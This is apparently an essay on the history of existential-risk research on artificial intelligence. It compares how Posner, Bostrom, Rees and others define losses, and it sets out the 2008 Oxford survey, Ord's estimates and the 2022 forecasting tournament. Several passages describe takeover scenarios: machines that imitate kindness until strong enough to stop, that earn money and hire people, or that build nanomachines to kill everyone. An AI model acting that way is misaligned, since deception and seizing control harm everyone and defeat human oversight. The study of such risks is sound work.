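David Friedman had described the upside of rapid scientific progress as the conversion of people into more or less immortal "near-gods". Posner doubted that this would be a gain, and thought that any gain would be smaller than the loss from extinction. He called the change a possible form of extinction because a near-god would be so unlike a person. He pointed out that people say the early hominids became extinct, not that they became us.

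Early hominids became modern humans through an unbroken line of parents and children, so extinction in Posner's sense can happen without anyone dying prematurely. Posner saw a break where Moravec saw continuity because he compared the two ends of a long line rather than one generation with the next. But the hominid example supports calling the change an extinction more than calling it a catastrophe, since few people regret that early hominids gave way to humans.

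Replacement by intelligent machines would also be hard to count as a catastrophe under Posner's cost-benefit method. He valued the loss from extinction at $600 trillion, half for people then alive and half for people who would never be born. If everyone alive chose to become a near-god, nobody would die. The loss would be at most $300 trillion, for the unborn humans, and zero if near-gods took their place and counted equally.

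Posner's suggestion is almost the reverse of Bostrom's view. In 2002 Bostrom counted a permanent failure to reach posthumanity as an existential disaster, so a permanent worldwide ban on human enhancement would cause an existential disaster in his sense, even though it would prevent an extinction in Posner's.

### A test of Bostrom's definition

Beard and Torres write in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of existential-risk research, that the field's first wave rested on an explicitly transhumanist worldview, in which people hope to use technology to go beyond human limits. This helps explain why Bostrom did not mention the human species when he defined existential risk as a threat to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would include descendants who had changed themselves beyond recognition.

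A hostile superintelligence might itself count as Earth-originating intelligent life, since it would be intelligent and people would have built it on Earth. If a machine can count as life, and the superintelligence killed everyone and carried on for a billion years, then Earth-originating intelligent life would not have died out. Yet Bostrom put badly programmed superintelligence among the "bangs", which he defined as the sudden extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life.

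The definition's other clause, about permanently and drastically curtailing potential, can cover replacement by intelligent machines. When introducing his grid of risks, Bostrom explained that a terminal risk either annihilates its victims or cripples them so badly that they can no longer live "the sort of life they aspire to". A machine that turned the solar system into a calculating device would end every human aspiration, so the disaster would be existential even if some intelligence survived.

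This makes the disaster harder to place in Bostrom's four classes, and on a strict reading it belongs to none of them. It is not a bang if the machine counts as surviving intelligent life, nor a crunch, because human life does not continue. Shrieks and whimpers both require posthumanity, which for Bostrom is a society that people might one day become. A solitary calculating machine is not a society, nor something people could become.

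In the footnote on crunches, Bostrom seems to treat any superintelligence that is not very limited as a form of posthumanity. A machine that killed everyone would then be a shriek, and artificial intelligence, well known for ranking fourth among the bangs, would drop off that list. The simplest explanation for its place there is that Bostrom used "humankind" and "Earth-originating intelligent life" as if they meant the same thing, since the entry refers to annihilating humankind.

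In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) reworded the definition of existential risk to cover threats that would either end Earth-originating intelligent life too early or permanently ruin its prospects of "desirable future development". He used "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life because he saw no reason to think that the boundary of a biological species matches what is valuable. In his view, people evolving or altering themselves into something else need not be a catastrophe, and permanently preventing such a change might be one.

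The 2013 paper also replaced the four classes. In one of the new ones, "flawed realization", humanity reaches close to the greatest possible control over nature but uses it in a way that achieves little of value. According to a footnote, a sufficiently powerful civilisation of superintelligent machines can count as having reached this level, so a hostile superintelligence that goes on to develop its powers fits the class. One of Bostrom's examples of flawed realization matches Leslie's earlier objection to replacement. In it, machines that lack consciousness replace biological intelligence, creating a rich and capable civilisation with arguably nobody there to enjoy it.

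The new wording therefore handles the case better than the old, but Bostrom acknowledged that flawed realization, unlike extinction and stagnation, depends on a value judgement. Suppose machines killed everyone and then lived conscious, happy lives for billions of years. Someone who cared only about the total value of the future might deny that this was an existential catastrophe, although it would be the largest mass murder in history. Accepting the definition does not mean excusing the killing, since an event can be terrible without being an existential catastrophe.

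Bostrom did not always use "humanity" in his wider sense. He considered the possibility that, after a disaster, another intelligent species would evolve on Earth and replace an "extinct humanity". The new species would also be intelligent life that originated on Earth, so by his stated definition humanity would have disappeared for a time and then returned. He still counted the disaster as an extinction, which suggests that he meant people and whatever descends from them.

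Uncertainty about whether machines are conscious does not remove the risk. Bostrom argued that an outcome can count as an existential risk if people reasonably judge that it might be existentially bad, even if it would in fact do no harm. He also thought that delaying the use of the universe's resources by several million years would matter little compared with getting the arrangements right. If so, people who cannot tell whether their machines are conscious lose very little by waiting until they can. This is a strong answer to anyone who, like Moravec, welcomes replacement for the sake of what the successors might achieve.

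### Rees on electronic successors

Rees feared rogue machines but welcomed the prospect of machines succeeding humans. In an article on the world beyond 2050, written more than a decade after *Our Final Century*, he argued that biological brains face chemical and metabolic limits that computers largely escape. He expected machine thought to far exceed human thought over the next billion years. He did not know whether human-level artificial intelligence would take decades or centuries, but either would be a very short time on that scale.

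He suggested that people might start the transition this century to electronic, potentially immortal beings that spread far beyond the Earth. The "darker view" was that human folly might prevent it. In that passage, the loss is that these successors would never exist, so a plague that ended civilisation would be a disaster partly because nobody would be left to build them.

Like Moravec, Rees expected the machines to prefer space. He wrote that the Earth suits organic creatures, but that interplanetary and interstellar space may suit advanced machines better. He did not describe them coming back for the planet, as Moravec did, so his hope is compatible with humans surviving at home. He did not say that he would welcome successors who ended the human species.

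### Which outcomes count as a loss

These differences can change the size of the hazard even when writers agree about what will happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that machines have a 30 per cent chance of replacing humanity this century. In a third of these cases they do it by force and create nothing of value. In another third people choose conscious successors, and in the rest they choose successors that turn out to feel nothing. Counting every end of the human species as a loss gives a risk of 30 per cent. Bostrom's 2013 wording gives 20 per cent, and counting only violent replacement gives 10.

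In the table, gradual displacement means machines outcompete people until no people remain, and merger means people turn themselves into machines or something close to them. Some entries are inferences from an author's general position.

| Author | Violent takeover | Gradual displacement | Voluntary replacement | Merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Expected a painless takeover, which he did not count as a loss | No | No, a gain | No, though it only postpones the loss of the individual |
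| Kurzweil | Yes | Expected merger to prevent it | Discussed mainly as merger | No, a gain |
| Leslie | Yes | Yes | Yes, at least if the machines are not conscious | Not discussed in the article |
| Posner | Yes | Probably | Probably | Possibly, as a form of extinction |
| Bostrom, 2002 | Yes | Yes, if what people value disappears | Only if the successors achieve little of what is desirable | No, unless the result is very narrow |
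| Bostrom, 2013 | Yes, if it destroys the potential for a desirable future | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, if the successors are not conscious | No, if the result is desirable; preventing it forever may be a loss |
| Rees | Yes | Unclear; welcomed successors in space | Unclear | Not discussed in the article |

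## Probabilities side by side: the 2008 Oxford volume and survey

Leslie, Rees and Posner never estimated the probability of a disaster caused by intelligent machines, and Bostrom gave such a disaster only a place in a list. In July 2008, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, held a conference on global catastrophic risks and asked attendees to estimate the probability of each of several hazards. The collection edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic came out the same month. The hazard with the most pages in the book had the lowest probability of causing extinction in the survey, while artificial intelligence was near the top in both pages and probability.

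### Thirteen hazards in 311 pages

The table counts the pages of the book's thirteen chapters on single hazards, including their references. The groups are the editors' own.

| Chapter | Pages | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear terrorism | 48 | Hostile acts |
| Artificial intelligence | 38 | Unintended consequences |
| Biotechnology | 31 | Hostile acts |
| Supernovae, solar flares and cosmic rays | 25 | Nature |
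| Nanotechnology | 23 | Hostile acts |
| Climate change | 22 | Unintended consequences |
| Plagues and pandemics | 21 | Unintended consequences |
| Nuclear war | 21 | Hostile acts |
| Super-volcanoes | 17 | Nature |
| Physics experiments | 17 | Unintended consequences |
| Comets and asteroids | 16 | Nature |
| Social collapse | 16 | Unintended consequences |
| Totalitarian government | 16 | Hostile acts |

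Artificial intelligence has 12 per cent of these pages, 14 pages more than an even division would have given it. Part of nuclear terrorism's lead comes from its eight-page reference list. Without references, nuclear terrorism has 40 pages and artificial intelligence has 35.

Adding up the pages of chapters on related hazards changes the order. The two nuclear chapters total 69 pages, the three on natural hazards 58, and the two on disease 52, so artificial intelligence drops from second place to fourth.

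Intelligent machines also come up in the bioethicist James Hughes's chapter on beliefs about the end of the world. He discusses the "singularity" as a form of techno-millennialism, the secular counterpart of the religious expectation that the world is about to end or be transformed. The book therefore treats superintelligence both as a hazard and as an idea that may attract people for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

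In their introduction, Bostrom and Cirkovic call pandemics "indisputably one of the biggest" global catastrophic risks of the day. They write that artificial intelligence is neither an ongoing nor an imminent risk, and that people disagree more about whether it is a serious concern. In the long term, however, they think machines more intelligent than people could be one of the main challenges to humanity's future, and "arguably" the main one. They also think nanotechnology poses virtually no risk now but could pose an extremely severe one in the future. They do not say which of the two technologies will be more dangerous.

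The editors included hazards that nobody could measure because, they argued, a book limited to measurable risks would leave out many of the largest. For example, there is no rigorous way to work out the probability of a biological terrorist attack within a decade. Baum especially welcomed the chapters on artificial intelligence and nanotechnology, which he called "exotic" hazards that lacked strong institutional support for research.

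Rees's foreword gave artificial intelligence two sentences, after longer passages on climate change, species loss and biological terrorism. He wrote that a superintelligent machine could be the last invention that humans "need ever make", restoring the word he had left out in 2003, but he still left out Good's condition that the machine be docile.

### The survey's answers

Participants at the conference, held from 17 to 20 July, received an informal questionnaire. It asked for their best guess at the chance of each type of disaster before 2100, at three levels of severity. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the results. A disaster that kills everyone also counts towards the two lower levels. The first three columns of figures give the median answers, and the last divides the median for extinction by the median for a million deaths.

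| Hazard | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | Extinction as a share of the million-death figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 1 in 5 |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 1 in 2 |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | 1 in 25 |
| Biggest single engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 1 in 15 |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 1 in 30 |
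| Biggest single nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 1 in 10 |
| Biggest single natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 1 in 1,200 |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | 1 in 500 |
| Any cause | Not given | Not given | 19% | |

Artificial intelligence ranks seventh of the eight hazards by probability of causing a million deaths, ties for fifth for a billion, and ties for first for extinction. Every hazard's probability falls as the death toll rises, but the probability for artificial intelligence falls by a much smaller proportion than the others.

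Nuclear war shows why the other figures fall so fast. According to Reason's *The End of Humanity*, a report on the conference, the arms-control expert Joseph Cirincione estimated that an all-out war between the United States and Russia would immediately kill up to 286 million people. That is far more than a million but far less than a billion, so most of the deaths at the higher levels would have to come from nuclear winter.

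A nuclear terrorist could probably destroy one city, so the chance of extinction is tiny. But it may not be zero. As the Oxford volume points out, terrorists might trick a government into launching its own missiles.

Yudkowsky told the conference that people would have nowhere to hide from an unfriendly superintelligence. Someone who agrees would expect a machine able to kill a billion people to be able to kill the rest, and so would give a billion deaths and human extinction nearly equal probabilities. The survey medians fit this view, since both are 5 per cent. The median for a million deaths is twice as high, so some respondents apparently also expected smaller disasters that people would bring under control.

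Nanotechnology weapons also received a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction, but for different reasons. At the conference, Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix described desktop factories in which tiny machines could make weapons of any sort. An army could use such weapons on one city or one enemy, as armies use weapons now, which would account for the 25 per cent chance of a million deaths. Extinction would require a much larger attack or a war that nobody could stop.

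Engineered pandemics, like artificial intelligence, move up the ranking as the death toll rises. The same respondents, answering at the same time, thought a natural pandemic twice as likely as an engineered one to kill a million people, but only half as likely to kill a billion and one-fortieth as likely to kill everyone.

Nanotechnology has a small lead, rather than a tie for first place, if its two rows, for accidents and weapons, are separate risks that add up to 5.5 per cent. On that count, the respondents agreed with Bostrom's 2002 ranking, which put nanotechnology ahead of badly programmed superintelligence. But Bostrom had also ranked nuclear war above superintelligence, while the respondents thought nuclear war was one-fifth as likely to cause extinction.

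### How far to trust the medians

Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They plotted each answer as a grey dot but did not say how many people had answered.

According to IEET's *Some Pics from the Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford* (2008), the organisers wanted to bring together some of the book's authors, so the survey is not an independent check on the book. The respondents also probably took such dangers more seriously than most people, since they had travelled to a conference on global catastrophe. In *Yaaay! We're doomed!* (2008), a blog post written four days after the conference, Sandberg warned that asking people for likelihoods invites cognitive biases, politics and the confusion of probability with concern.

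Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, which may have raised some figures, because they thought some people might have left a row blank to mean zero. Suppose that six people gave artificial intelligence 2, 4, 5, 5, 10 and 20 per cent, and four others left the row blank because they thought superintelligence impossible. The median of the six answers is 5 per cent, but adding four zeros lowers it to 3 per cent. This problem would affect artificial intelligence and nanotechnology more than war or disease, because hardly anyone thinks a war or a plague impossible.

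A median also doesn't show how far people disagreed. In July 2019, users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave a median estimate of 1 per cent for the chance that nobody would be alive in 2100, but their mean estimate was 8 per cent because a minority gave much higher figures.

Equal medians also do not mean that individuals gave equal answers. Suppose three people put the chance of a billion deaths from artificial intelligence at 5, 5 and 20 per cent, and the chance of extinction, in the same order, at 1, 5 and 5 per cent. Both medians are 5 per cent, but only the second person thinks that a machine that killed a billion people would certainly kill everyone. The table is compatible with the all-or-nothing view of superintelligence but does not prove that most respondents held it.

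The rows overlap too. Nuclear wars are wars, and armies would presumably use nanotechnology weapons in wars. Respondents gave all wars a 4 per cent chance of causing extinction and nuclear wars only 1 per cent, so many of them were probably thinking of future weapons. The boundary between artificial intelligence and nanotechnology is just as unclear. In the takeover Yudkowsky imagined, a machine builds nanomachines and uses them against people, so a respondent could have counted the deaths in either row.

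The ranking also depends on which hazards the questionnaire listed. Artificial intelligence tied for first among only eight, and the list left out climate change, asteroids, physics experiments and totalitarian government. Respondents could add others, and several suggested a totalitarian world government, climate disasters, resource shortages and threats not yet specified. Sandberg counted unforeseen disasters among the conference's top existential concerns, alongside biological weapons, nanotechnology weapons and superintelligence. The eight extinction figures add up to about 17.6 per cent, against a total of 19. The difference doesn't measure the risk from other hazards, because medians need not add up to the total and overlaps between the hazards make the sum too high.

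The questionnaire's wording made some hazards more likely to reach the lower death tolls. It covered the total killed in all wars but only the biggest single pandemic. Dozens of wars over nine decades can easily kill a million people between them, whereas a pandemic had to reach that number alone. This hardly affects the extinction estimates, because extinction can happen only once.

Peter Taylor, who wrote the Oxford volume's chapter on insurance, described two earlier polls in which the question asked had an even greater effect on the answers. In 2005, the insurer Swiss Re asked executives of multinational companies what most threatened their finances, and they ranked computer-related risk first and natural disasters seventh. In 2007, the World Economic Forum asked business leaders, economists and academics about risks over the next ten years, and they expected pandemics, disease in developing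 countries, and war to kill the most people. Computers came first in 2005 because the executives were considering financial risk, presumably not superintelligence.

Respondents' policy recommendations did not simply follow their ranking of the risks. Several called for nuclear disarmament or smaller arsenals, and there was much interest in defences against the misuse of biotechnology. They disagreed about artificial intelligence and nanotechnology, with some wanting governments to avoid funding these technologies and others wanting crash programmes to make sure they ended up in the right hands. Respondents thought nuclear war less likely than superintelligence to cause extinction, but disarmament may have been popular because they knew how to do it.

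### Ord's estimates of 2020

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who co-authored a talk at the 2008 conference, gave his own figures in *The Precipice* (2020). Aird (2020) recorded them alongside the survey's in a database of existential-risk estimates. Respondents to the 2008 survey estimated the chance of extinction before 2100, whereas Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe, which need not kill everyone, by 2120.

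| Hazard | 2008 survey: extinction by 2100 | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 5% | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 2% | 3% |
| Nanotechnology | 5% (weapons), 0.5% (accident) | Part of 2% for "other anthropogenic risks" |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.1% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Climate change | Not asked | 0.1% |
| Super-volcanoes | Not asked | 0.01% |
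| Asteroids and comets | Not asked | 0.0001% |
| All causes | 19% | 17% |

The two totals are close, but artificial intelligence makes up about three-fifths of Ord's total and about a quarter of the 2008 survey's. In the survey, artificial intelligence was five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, and in Ord's list it is a hundred times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe.

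Ord's longer period explains very little of the rise from 5 per cent to 10. At a constant yearly risk, 5 per cent over the 92 years to 2100 would become about 5.4 per cent over a century. His wider definition might explain the rest, since it includes machines permanently seizing control without killing everyone. The rise is therefore not clear evidence that anyone had become more worried about artificial intelligence.

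The falls in the estimates are better evidence of differences in opinion. Every extinction is also an existential catastrophe, so Ord's wider question should have produced higher figures for all the hazards. But his figure for nuclear war is a tenth of the survey's, and his 2 per cent for a group that includes nanotechnology is less than half of what the respondents gave nanotechnology weapons alone. These gaps must come from opinion, apart from any nanotechnology disasters that Ord would have counted under artificial intelligence. Artificial intelligence had a larger lead in 2020 at least partly because the estimates for other hazards had fallen.

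The difference between Ord's estimates and the survey's may not reflect a change of mind. Ord was one person, the survey's figures were medians for a group, and he might have given the same estimates in 2008. He also asked readers to treat his numbers as showing "the right order of magnitude" and not as precise.

Aird warned that the estimates in the database were probably not very independent, because many of the people who made them had seen one another's figures or talked at length. Ord and the 2008 respondents belonged to overlapping circles, so their agreement that artificial intelligence ranks at or near the top of the hazards is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be.

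There is also less agreement on the probabilities than on the ranking. James Fodor, who wrote a critique of Ord's book, put the existential risk from artificial intelligence over a century at 0.05 per cent, one two-hundredth of Ord's figure, while the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put it at 50 per cent. Fodor considered only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, and he said that nobody should take his numbers very seriously. He still ranked AI above engineered pandemics, which he put at 0.0002 per cent, though that figure covers only extinction.

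Even one person's figures can vary widely. In a 2014 interview, Stuart Armstrong put the chance that humanity would not survive artificial intelligence at 33, 40 or 50 per cent, and said the number "fluctuates a lot". In 2015, he and Dennis Pamlin published a range of 0 to 10 per cent for the chance that artificial intelligence would kill everyone or permanently destroy civilisation within a century. The two estimates may answer different questions, since the interview set no clear time limit and Aird could not tell exactly what Armstrong was estimating. Pamlin and Armstrong put nuclear war at 0.005 per cent and nanotechnology at 0.01 per cent, so their range for artificial intelligence runs from below both to at least a thousand times higher than either.

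### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much more careful comparison from June to October 2022. Its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes forecasts about nuclear weapons, disease and artificial intelligence from 80 experts in fields relevant to existential risk and 89 superforecasters. Unlike the people at Oxford, these forecasters had to explain their numbers and had incentives to persuade one another.

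Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about the long-run threat from artificial intelligence. Four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views. Both groups answered the same questions over the same period, so differences in wording cannot explain the gap between them, though they could explain part of the gap between Ord and the 2008 survey.

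The disease estimates can be roughly compared with those from 2008. The median superforecaster thought there was a 0.8 per cent chance that engineered pathogens would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. A tenth of humanity was about 800 million people in 2022, slightly below the Oxford survey's threshold of a billion deaths, for which the median estimate had been 10 per cent. The five-year limit would exclude a slow pandemic, but that can hardly account for a twelvefold difference, most of which probably comes from who answered.

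The tournament's figures for disease and artificial intelligence are not strictly comparable. Forecasters debated artificial intelligence for months, but the organisers asked about engineered pathogens in a separate survey, without the same debate, because they feared that discussion might spread dangerous information.

Neither group is obviously more likely to be right. Specialists know more about their own hazard, but people who already think a hazard is grave are more likely to make a career of studying it. Superforecasters have done well on political and economic questions that resolve within a year or two, which is a poor test of judgement about 2100. Some of the tournament's short-range questions have now resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, one aim of the study was to learn whether forecasters who were more accurate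 on such questions gave higher or lower estimates of existential risk.

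## The first publications to rank artificial intelligence above all other hazards, 2010 to 2013

In the Oxford survey of 2008, superintelligence and nanotechnology weapons had the same median probability of causing extinction. Over the next five years, a few writers ranked superintelligence above every other hazard. Yudkowsky had already called smarter-than-human intelligence "probably the single most dangerous risk we face" in his chapter for the Oxford volume. Two of his colleagues at the Singularity Institute repeated the claim in 2011 and 2012, and one of them gave detailed reasons. Most better-known writers called artificial intelligence dangerous, or one of the greatest dangers, without ranking it first.

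### The earliest statements

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, asked whether a machine mind would help or harm people, but he did not compare it with other dangers in the abstract. His 2008 sentence seems to be the earliest clear ranking in a book, though someone may have made the same claim earlier on a mailing list or blog, where much of this discussion took place. He meant any smarter-than-human mind, including an enhanced human brain, so he ranked something slightly broader than artificial intelligence.

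The next statement came in "Yes, The Singularity is the Single Biggest Threat to Humanity", a blog post by Michael Anissimov, who was media director of the Singularity Institute, according to Digital Podcast. *Why I'm Not Afraid of the Singularity* (Munkittrick, 2011) quoted much of the post to dispute it.

In those passages, Anissimov argued that ordinary human morality is far more complicated than it feels, so a machine would lack it unless somebody built it in. Such a machine could copy itself, work without sleep and improve its own design, and it might kill people by ignoring what they need. Changing the Earth's surface temperature by more than a few dozen degrees would be enough to kill them. He did not compare machines with bombs or viruses there, so only the title supports the ranking.

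Munkittrick answered that a program would have no practical way to act on the physical world. People mine the metals and drill for the oil that factories need, most machines require a human operator, and engineers can cut off a computer's power. One reader objected that a superintelligent program on the internet could earn money and hire people, much as in the takeover Yudkowsky had imagined. Munkittrick conceded that a highly automated world full of networked robots would be dangerous. He thought such a world was a very long way off, since artificial intelligence could not yet match a cockroach, so his objection to Anissimov was largely about timing.

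### Muehlhauser's case for first place

Luke Muehlhauser, executive director of the Singularity Institute, made the first sustained case for the ranking in 2012. His *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* answered *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a long critique posted that May by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Muehlhauser (2012) wrote that artificial intelligence was "probably the most important" existential risk, and gave two reasons.

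One argument was that a superintelligence with humane goals could prevent every other existential catastrophe, whereas making nanotechnology or synthetic biology safe would only protect humanity for a few years or decades, until the next dangerous technology arrived. This is a good reason to work on artificial intelligence first, but it does not make artificial intelligence the most likely cause of disaster. To use invented figures, if nanotechnology had a 10 per cent chance of ending humanity and artificial intelligence had a 5 per cent chance, someone could still sensibly start with artificial intelligence if a friendly machine would remove both risks.

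A commenter pointed out that Muehlhauser had treated managing the risk and building a friendly superintelligence as the same thing. If governments instead banned dangerous research, people would be safe from machines but would still face every other hazard, and the asymmetry would disappear. Muehlhauser replied that a ban would be much harder to enforce than one on nuclear weapons, which require rare material and heavy equipment. He said that artificial intelligence research needs only "a few computers", and that an inspector could not recognise dangerous code before anyone had built a dangerous machine. His answer depends on how much hardware such a machine would need. If it took a vast building of specialised chips, governments could look for it much as they look for enrichment plants.

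Muehlhauser's other reason was that artificial intelligence was probably the first existential risk people would have to face. He said a blog post had room for only a tiny fraction of his evidence, and he referred readers elsewhere for forecasts of when such machines might arrive. He also argued that a disaster with machines would be more likely than others to kill everyone. Some people would survive a nuclear war, an engineered plague, a supervolcano or many asteroid impacts, for example in underground bunkers, but a superintelligence could seek out the survivors and kill them.

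The point about survivors matters less for a list of global catastrophes, the kind Karnofsky preferred. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation on existential risk* (2014), he told Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser that global catastrophic risks were the right risks to be interested in.

### Bostrom and the Cambridge centre

Bostrom did not put artificial intelligence first in his major paper of the period, a 2013 article on existential risk as a global priority. He wrote that most of the biggest existential risks seemed to come from possible future technologies, and gave advanced forms of "biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology, and machine intelligence" as examples without ranking them. He added that no rigorous method could give precise probabilities for such speculative scenarios. He had already published his argument about the goals of intelligent machines, so he was not leaving them unranked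 for lack of interest. He also named the three technologies together in a 2012 interview with the journalist Ross Andersen for The Atlantic.

In the paper, Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Sooner or later somebody might draw a "black ball", a technology that is easy to make, does enormous harm and allows no effective defence. Nuclear weapons could have been one if they had not needed a rare and expensive ingredient. In any large population a few people would use such a technology, so civilisation could not last. The illustration fits a virus better than a machine, and it is close to Rees's reason for fearing engineered disease.

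Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 to direct some of the university's intellectual resources towards securing humanity's long-term future. In their founding statement, they wrote that many scientists feared new dangers of extinction from human technology, and they named artificial intelligence, biotechnology and artificial life, nanotechnology, and extreme climate change as possible sources. They listed artificial intelligence first but did not call it the greatest danger. They said that the seriousness of all these risks was hard to assess and that this was itself a reason for concern.

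### Authors who argued only that machines were dangerous

The Singularity Institute's introduction to the subject contains no ranking. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, argued that machines might find other uses for the energy and materials that keep people alive, and might imitate kindness until they were strong enough to stop. But they wrote that nobody could be confident of human-level machines within the next few decades, and asked only that safety planning allow for the possibility. For an overview of extinction risks, they recommended Bostrom's 2002 paper, in which badly programmed superintelligence is fourth among the sudden extinctions. They also wrote that a machine smarter than people could help to "avert long-term nuclear risks", which anticipates Muehlhauser's claim about solving the other hazards.

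In "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argued that people will probably build human-level machines, that these will lead to more intelligent ones, and that those will lead to superintelligence, unless something such as nuclear war prevents it. He thought the result could bring cures for disease or the end of the human race, which made the subject worth studying even if the chance was small. The paper treats nuclear war as an obstacle to superintelligence and does not compare the two as threats.

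Muehlhauser was more cautious in "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" (2012), which he wrote with Anna Salamon, also of the Singularity Institute, for an academic collection. They argued that human-level machines had a substantial chance of arriving before 2100, that an intelligence explosion might well follow, and that an uncontrolled one could destroy everything people value. He went further in his reply to Karnofsky, an online post meant mostly for a broad audience, and ranked artificial intelligence first.

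### Andersen and Barrat, 2013

Two works for general readers brought the ranking to a wider public in 2013, though both give only indirect evidence for it. Andersen wrote an essay for the magazine Aeon about Bostrom's institute and its concerns. *Is artificial intelligence more of a threat to humanity than an asteroid*, a short notice of the essay on io9, said that these thinkers considered artificial intelligence a much deadlier threat than asteroids, global warming or nuclear war. The comparison omits engineered disease and nanotechnology, the two hazards that Bostrom usually named beside machine intelligence, so it does not show that they ranked artificial intelligence first.

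James Barrat, a documentary film-maker, published *Our Final Invention* later in the year. In an extract, *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, he describes how Good came to the idea of an intelligence explosion. Good had opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, because he thought people needed better thinking to deal with war, pollution and nuclear weapons. Good's former assistant told Barrat that Good later changed his mind. In notes from 1998, Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would prevent anyone from stopping the machines. This reversal does not amount to ranking machines above other hazards.

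Seth Baum, who had helped to survey artificial intelligence researchers in 2009, reviewed James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* in Scientific American. He wrote that some people thought artificial intelligence was a greater danger than climate change, nuclear weapons, biotechnology or nanotechnology. He said that Barrat set out the case for and against this view and was convinced that trouble lay ahead. Baum was less sure. He thought a transformative machine might arrive within decades and make climate change irrelevant, or that progress might be much less dramatic. He was willing only to rank artificial intelligence well above a major asteroid impact, a modest claim because such impacts are so rare.

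The table sorts the main texts by the place their authors gave to artificial intelligence.

| Text | Place of artificial intelligence | Hazards mentioned alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's chapter, 2008 | First, as part of smarter-than-human intelligence | Several, including nanotechnology |
| Anissimov's post, 2011, as Munkittrick quotes it | First, in the title | None as a rival |
| Muehlhauser, 2012 | First | Nuclear war, plague, nanotechnology, volcanoes, asteroids |
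| Cambridge founding statement, 2012 | Among the greatest | Biotechnology, nanotechnology, climate change |
| Bostrom, 2013 | Among the greatest | Biotechnology, nanotechnology |
| Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2010 | Dangerous, with no rank | Nuclear risks, which machines might reduce |
| Chalmers, 2010 | Dangerous, with no rank | Nuclear war, as an obstacle |
| Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012 | Dangerous, with no rank | None as a rival |

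### Karnofsky's critique of the Singularity Institute

Karnofsky wrote the most detailed criticism of the Singularity Institute during these years, though he did not think its subject silly. In June 2010, GiveWell (2010) acknowledged "enormous risks and upsides" in artificial intelligence and regretted that many people laughed it off, but declined to recommend the institute to donors. By 2012, after long conversations with the institute's supporters, Karnofsky had concluded that its work would most likely have no effect, but was more likely to increase the danger than to reduce it.

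Karnofsky first attacked the institute's plan to build a machine with provably good goals. Even if the institute wrote a formal argument that its machine was safe, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people checked it, he thought the chance of a disastrous outcome would be above 90 per cent. The designers might have chosen the wrong goals, expressed the right ones wrongly, or given the machine a faulty picture of the world. Complicated plans usually fail without feedback, and nobody could run an experiment first. Cryptographers still find mistakes in proofs of security after decades of practice. Anyone who accepts this objection has reason to fear superintelligence more than the institute did, if somebody builds the kind it had in mind.

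Karnofsky's main alternative was what he called "tool" AI. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An "agent" would make the same calculation and then carry out the result itself. Karnofsky thought that nearly all software worked as a tool, that very intelligent software could too, and that a tool would have no reason to deceive its users or resist them. People could even ask it how to design a safe agent. He accused the institute of assuming, with little argument, that advanced machines must be agents. Omohundro had built the same assumption into his definition of artificial intelligence, which included only systems that had goals and acted on them.

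Karnofsky also doubted that artificial intelligence would gain ability in a sudden jump, as the institute's scenario assumed. He expected specialised programs to overtake people in one field after another, changing the world so much that any theory from 2012 would be out of date by the time general intelligence arrived. He thought it more than 90 per cent likely that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would prove meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant. Unlike his first objection, this one would lower artificial intelligence's rank among hazards, because it makes the usual route to extinction less likely.

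Karnofsky mentioned the question of rank only in passing, writing among some lesser doubts that it was unclear "whether other risks to humanity are closer". He also thought it unclear that a powerful machine would attack people when it could bargain with them. He pointed out that people are much cleverer than mosquitoes, place no value on their welfare and would like to be rid of them in many places, yet have not exterminated them. He wrote that he would have thought the institute's case strong if these had been his only objections. He mostly disputed whether the institute could help, and to a much lesser extent whether it had chosen an important problem.

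Some supporters told Karnofsky that the institute deserved money even if its chance of success was tiny, because the stakes were so large. He rejected this reasoning, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, because it would let anyone demand money by promising a large enough benefit. He later wrote that he had for some time thought this was his main disagreement with most of the supporters (Karnofsky 2016). Matheny's calculation for asteroids has the same weakness if applied to machines. Yudkowsky also rejected the tiny-chance argument, so the institute's case for its ranking did not officially rest on it.

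### The replies

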